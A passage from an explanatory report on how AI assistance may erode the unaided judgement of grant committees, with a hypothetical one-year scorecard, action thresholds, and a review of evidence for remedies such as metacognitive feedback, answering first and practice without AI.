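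After the Omnibus, organisations already have a separate duty to take measures that support the development of AI literacy among staff who operate AI (Data Protection Report, 2026).

None of these provisions requires proof that an overseer can do the task without AI. A regulator might later interpret "necessary competence" to include that ability, but the text does not say so. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* argues that the law should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system, and that institutions should schedule practice without it, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot.

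*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's duty on automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness also has limits. Teaching people about automation bias in Skitka's flight experiments did not help them notice unannounced problems. A funder that wants evidence of competence will have to collect it voluntarily.

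### A one-year scorecard for the grant committee

Suppose the funder has 16 committees that use AI and 16 that never have, and both sets began the year at about the same level. After a year, the grant committee's scorecard might look like this (the figures are hypothetical).

| Indicator | Start | After a year | Committees without AI, after a year | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
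| Unaided score | 62 | 57 | 64 | Net loss of 7: −9 to 23 |
| Error detection (d′) | 1.81 | 1.16 | 1.59 | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| Follow-through | 14 of 15 (93%) | 9 of 12 (75%) | 90% | 47% to 91% |
| Added options | 8 | 3 | 9 | Gap of 6: 0 to 12 |
| Experienced members | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | Exact count |
| Recovery time | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | None |

Like the earlier calculation of trial size, the interval for the net loss is based on an assumed standard deviation of 10 points between committees' scores and a correlation of 0.7 between one test and the next. The interval for options is based on an assumed standard deviation of 3.

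Every indicator has got worse, but the committee's results prove very little. Its true net change could be anywhere from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 9. The three results from tests of errors and options are also compatible, though only just, with no difference from the committees without AI. Three bad results are more worrying than one, but these are not independent, because a committee that was tired or short of time that week would do badly on all of them.

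Pooling the committees helps much more than adding indicators. If the 16 committees that use AI have an average net loss of 7 points, the interval shrinks to roughly 2 to 12, so the funder can be fairly confident of some loss, though it could be small.

The funder should decide what will trigger action before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain bad ones away. These thresholds seem reasonable, but a funder with more at stake could set them lower:

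1. If a committee is at least 5 points behind on its unaided score and also behind on another test, the evaluator retests it within three months on new cases.
2. If the average net loss across all committees with AI is at least 5 points and its interval excludes zero, the funder introduces a remedy in all of them.
3. If fewer than four of a committee's seven members are experienced, the funder trains or recruits more without waiting for a test.

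In the example, the first two rules apply. The third doesn't yet, but it will if two more experienced members leave. The retest matters because the funder will look at many results. If the funder tests ten panels on four indicators each, about 2 of the 40 results will look unusual at the 5% level even if nothing has changed.

Some remedies also need stronger evidence than others. Asking members to write down their own ranking before they see the AI's takes little effort and does little harm if the loss turns out not to be real. If the AI were taken away, this committee would lose 21 points a round at first, so the funder should want much stronger evidence before doing that.

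### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Researchers have tested remedies for lost skill far less than they have tested the loss itself, and their experiments on remedies mostly concern individuals. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports one of the most direct tests, a randomised experiment in August 2026 in which 704 British adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without AI.

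During practice, some people received metacognitive feedback, which helps people monitor their own thinking. After each problem, it described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to watch for in their own understanding. Others could earn up to ten points per correct answer, but only one if they had asked the AI for the full solution.

| Condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Unaided score |
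|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

People who received feedback finished close to the group that never had AI. But so did people who had AI and no feedback. Their 3-point shortfall could easily be chance, so there may have been little loss to prevent. Across all the AI conditions, feedback raised the odds of a correct answer by 51%. This was significant on the planned one-sided test, though the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.98 to 2.33) just includes 1, which means no effect. The feedback group scored 5 points higher than the AI-only group, with a rough interval from 2.5 points lower to 12.5 points higher.

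The reward made people use the assistant less, but they did no better afterwards. Feedback instead seems to have interrupted a habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next one as well 70% of the time without feedback and 56% with it. A committee could try something similar with a page after each round showing which parts of the AI's drafts members changed and how many original applications they opened. Nobody has tested whether this works for groups, or whether the effect on individuals lasts longer than a single session.

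Several sources support having people answer first. Writers who thought of their own ideas before consulting AI did not converge on its suggestions, and quiz teams that had already agreed on an answer seldom gave up a correct one. Boudreaux says he sets out his own ideas before he asks a model anything. The experiments measured how people worked with AI, so they don't show that answering first preserves the ability to work without it. Still, answering first gives members some practice in every round, and their first rankings give the evaluator a record of individual judgement without extra work. The main risk is that members will answer carelessly because they know the AI's version is coming.

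The main evidence for scheduled practice without AI is the general finding that people forget what they don't use. Bainbridge recommended such practice and the Indian bank already does it, but no trial has compared committees that practise with committees that don't. Since airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills better than their reasoning, the grant committee should probably practise arguing over close decisions rather than filling in scoring sheets.

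A funder could answer the question by randomly choosing which of its AI-using committees hold practice sessions. The trial would need about 17 committees in each arm if practice prevented the whole 7-point loss, and about 65 in each arm if it prevented half.

Outage drills have the weakest evidence as a remedy, because nobody has measured whether they preserve skill. They are more useful for finding out what would go wrong. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) argues that organisations wrongly expect their abilities to return once they switch an AI off, and that they may keep using its categories and routines. For example, a committee might keep favouring long publication lists because the AI always did. The argument is conceptual, and Frimpong acknowledges how little is known. Amazon abandoned an AI hiring tool that was biased against women, but no public account shows whether three years of its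 scores changed how recruiters judged applicants. An evaluator running a drill should therefore record the committee's criteria as well as its score.

### Paying for skills that may never be used

Maintaining a skill in case AI fails can lower a group's overall performance. Suppose the grant committee does one real round in four without AI, and that this keeps its unaided score at 64 instead of 57. In each practice round it scores 64 when it could have scored 78, so it loses 14 points, or an average of 3.5 points across all rounds. If the AI fails in one round out of twenty, the preserved skill adds 7 points in that round, or an average of 0.35 across all rounds, which is a tenth of what the practice loses.

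Practising on old applications avoids that disadvantage to applicants, but each full session takes about 100 member hours. Whether it is worth the time depends mostly on how bad a failure would be. A funder that can postpone a meeting by a week has little reason to hold a session every quarter, but a hospital board that has to allocate beds during an outage might have good reason to.

The AI's unnoticed mistakes may matter more than its outages. If one in twenty summaries contains a serious error, the committee sees eight such errors a year. In the earlier example, less checking lowered the committee's catch rate by 12 percentage points, and lost skill lowered it by 5. Getting members to check as carefully as they can would therefore catch about one more error a year, while restoring their skill would catch one more every two and a half years. Checking is probably also cheaper to restore,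 so the funder should start with it.

Keeping one panel in ten working without AI, as suggested earlier, would lower that panel's score by 14 points in every round, or the average across all ten by 1.4 points. This reserve panel could take over from another panel in an emergency, though not from all nine at once, and the evaluator could keep comparing it with the panels that use AI. But it would not notice a false sentence in a summary that only another panel reads. Even with a reserve that can replace the AI, every panel that uses the AI has to be able to judge and correct it.

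Some unaided skills may also stop being useful for checking. According to the World Economic Forum piece, experts with doctorates score about 65% on GPQA, a test of advanced science, while the leading model now scores about 94%. An expert who redoes the AI's work on such questions and gets a different answer will usually be wrong. If AI also comes to outperform experts at assessing grants, the committee would do better to spend its practice time on tracing claims to their sources, noticing what a summary leaves out, and deciding what the money is for.
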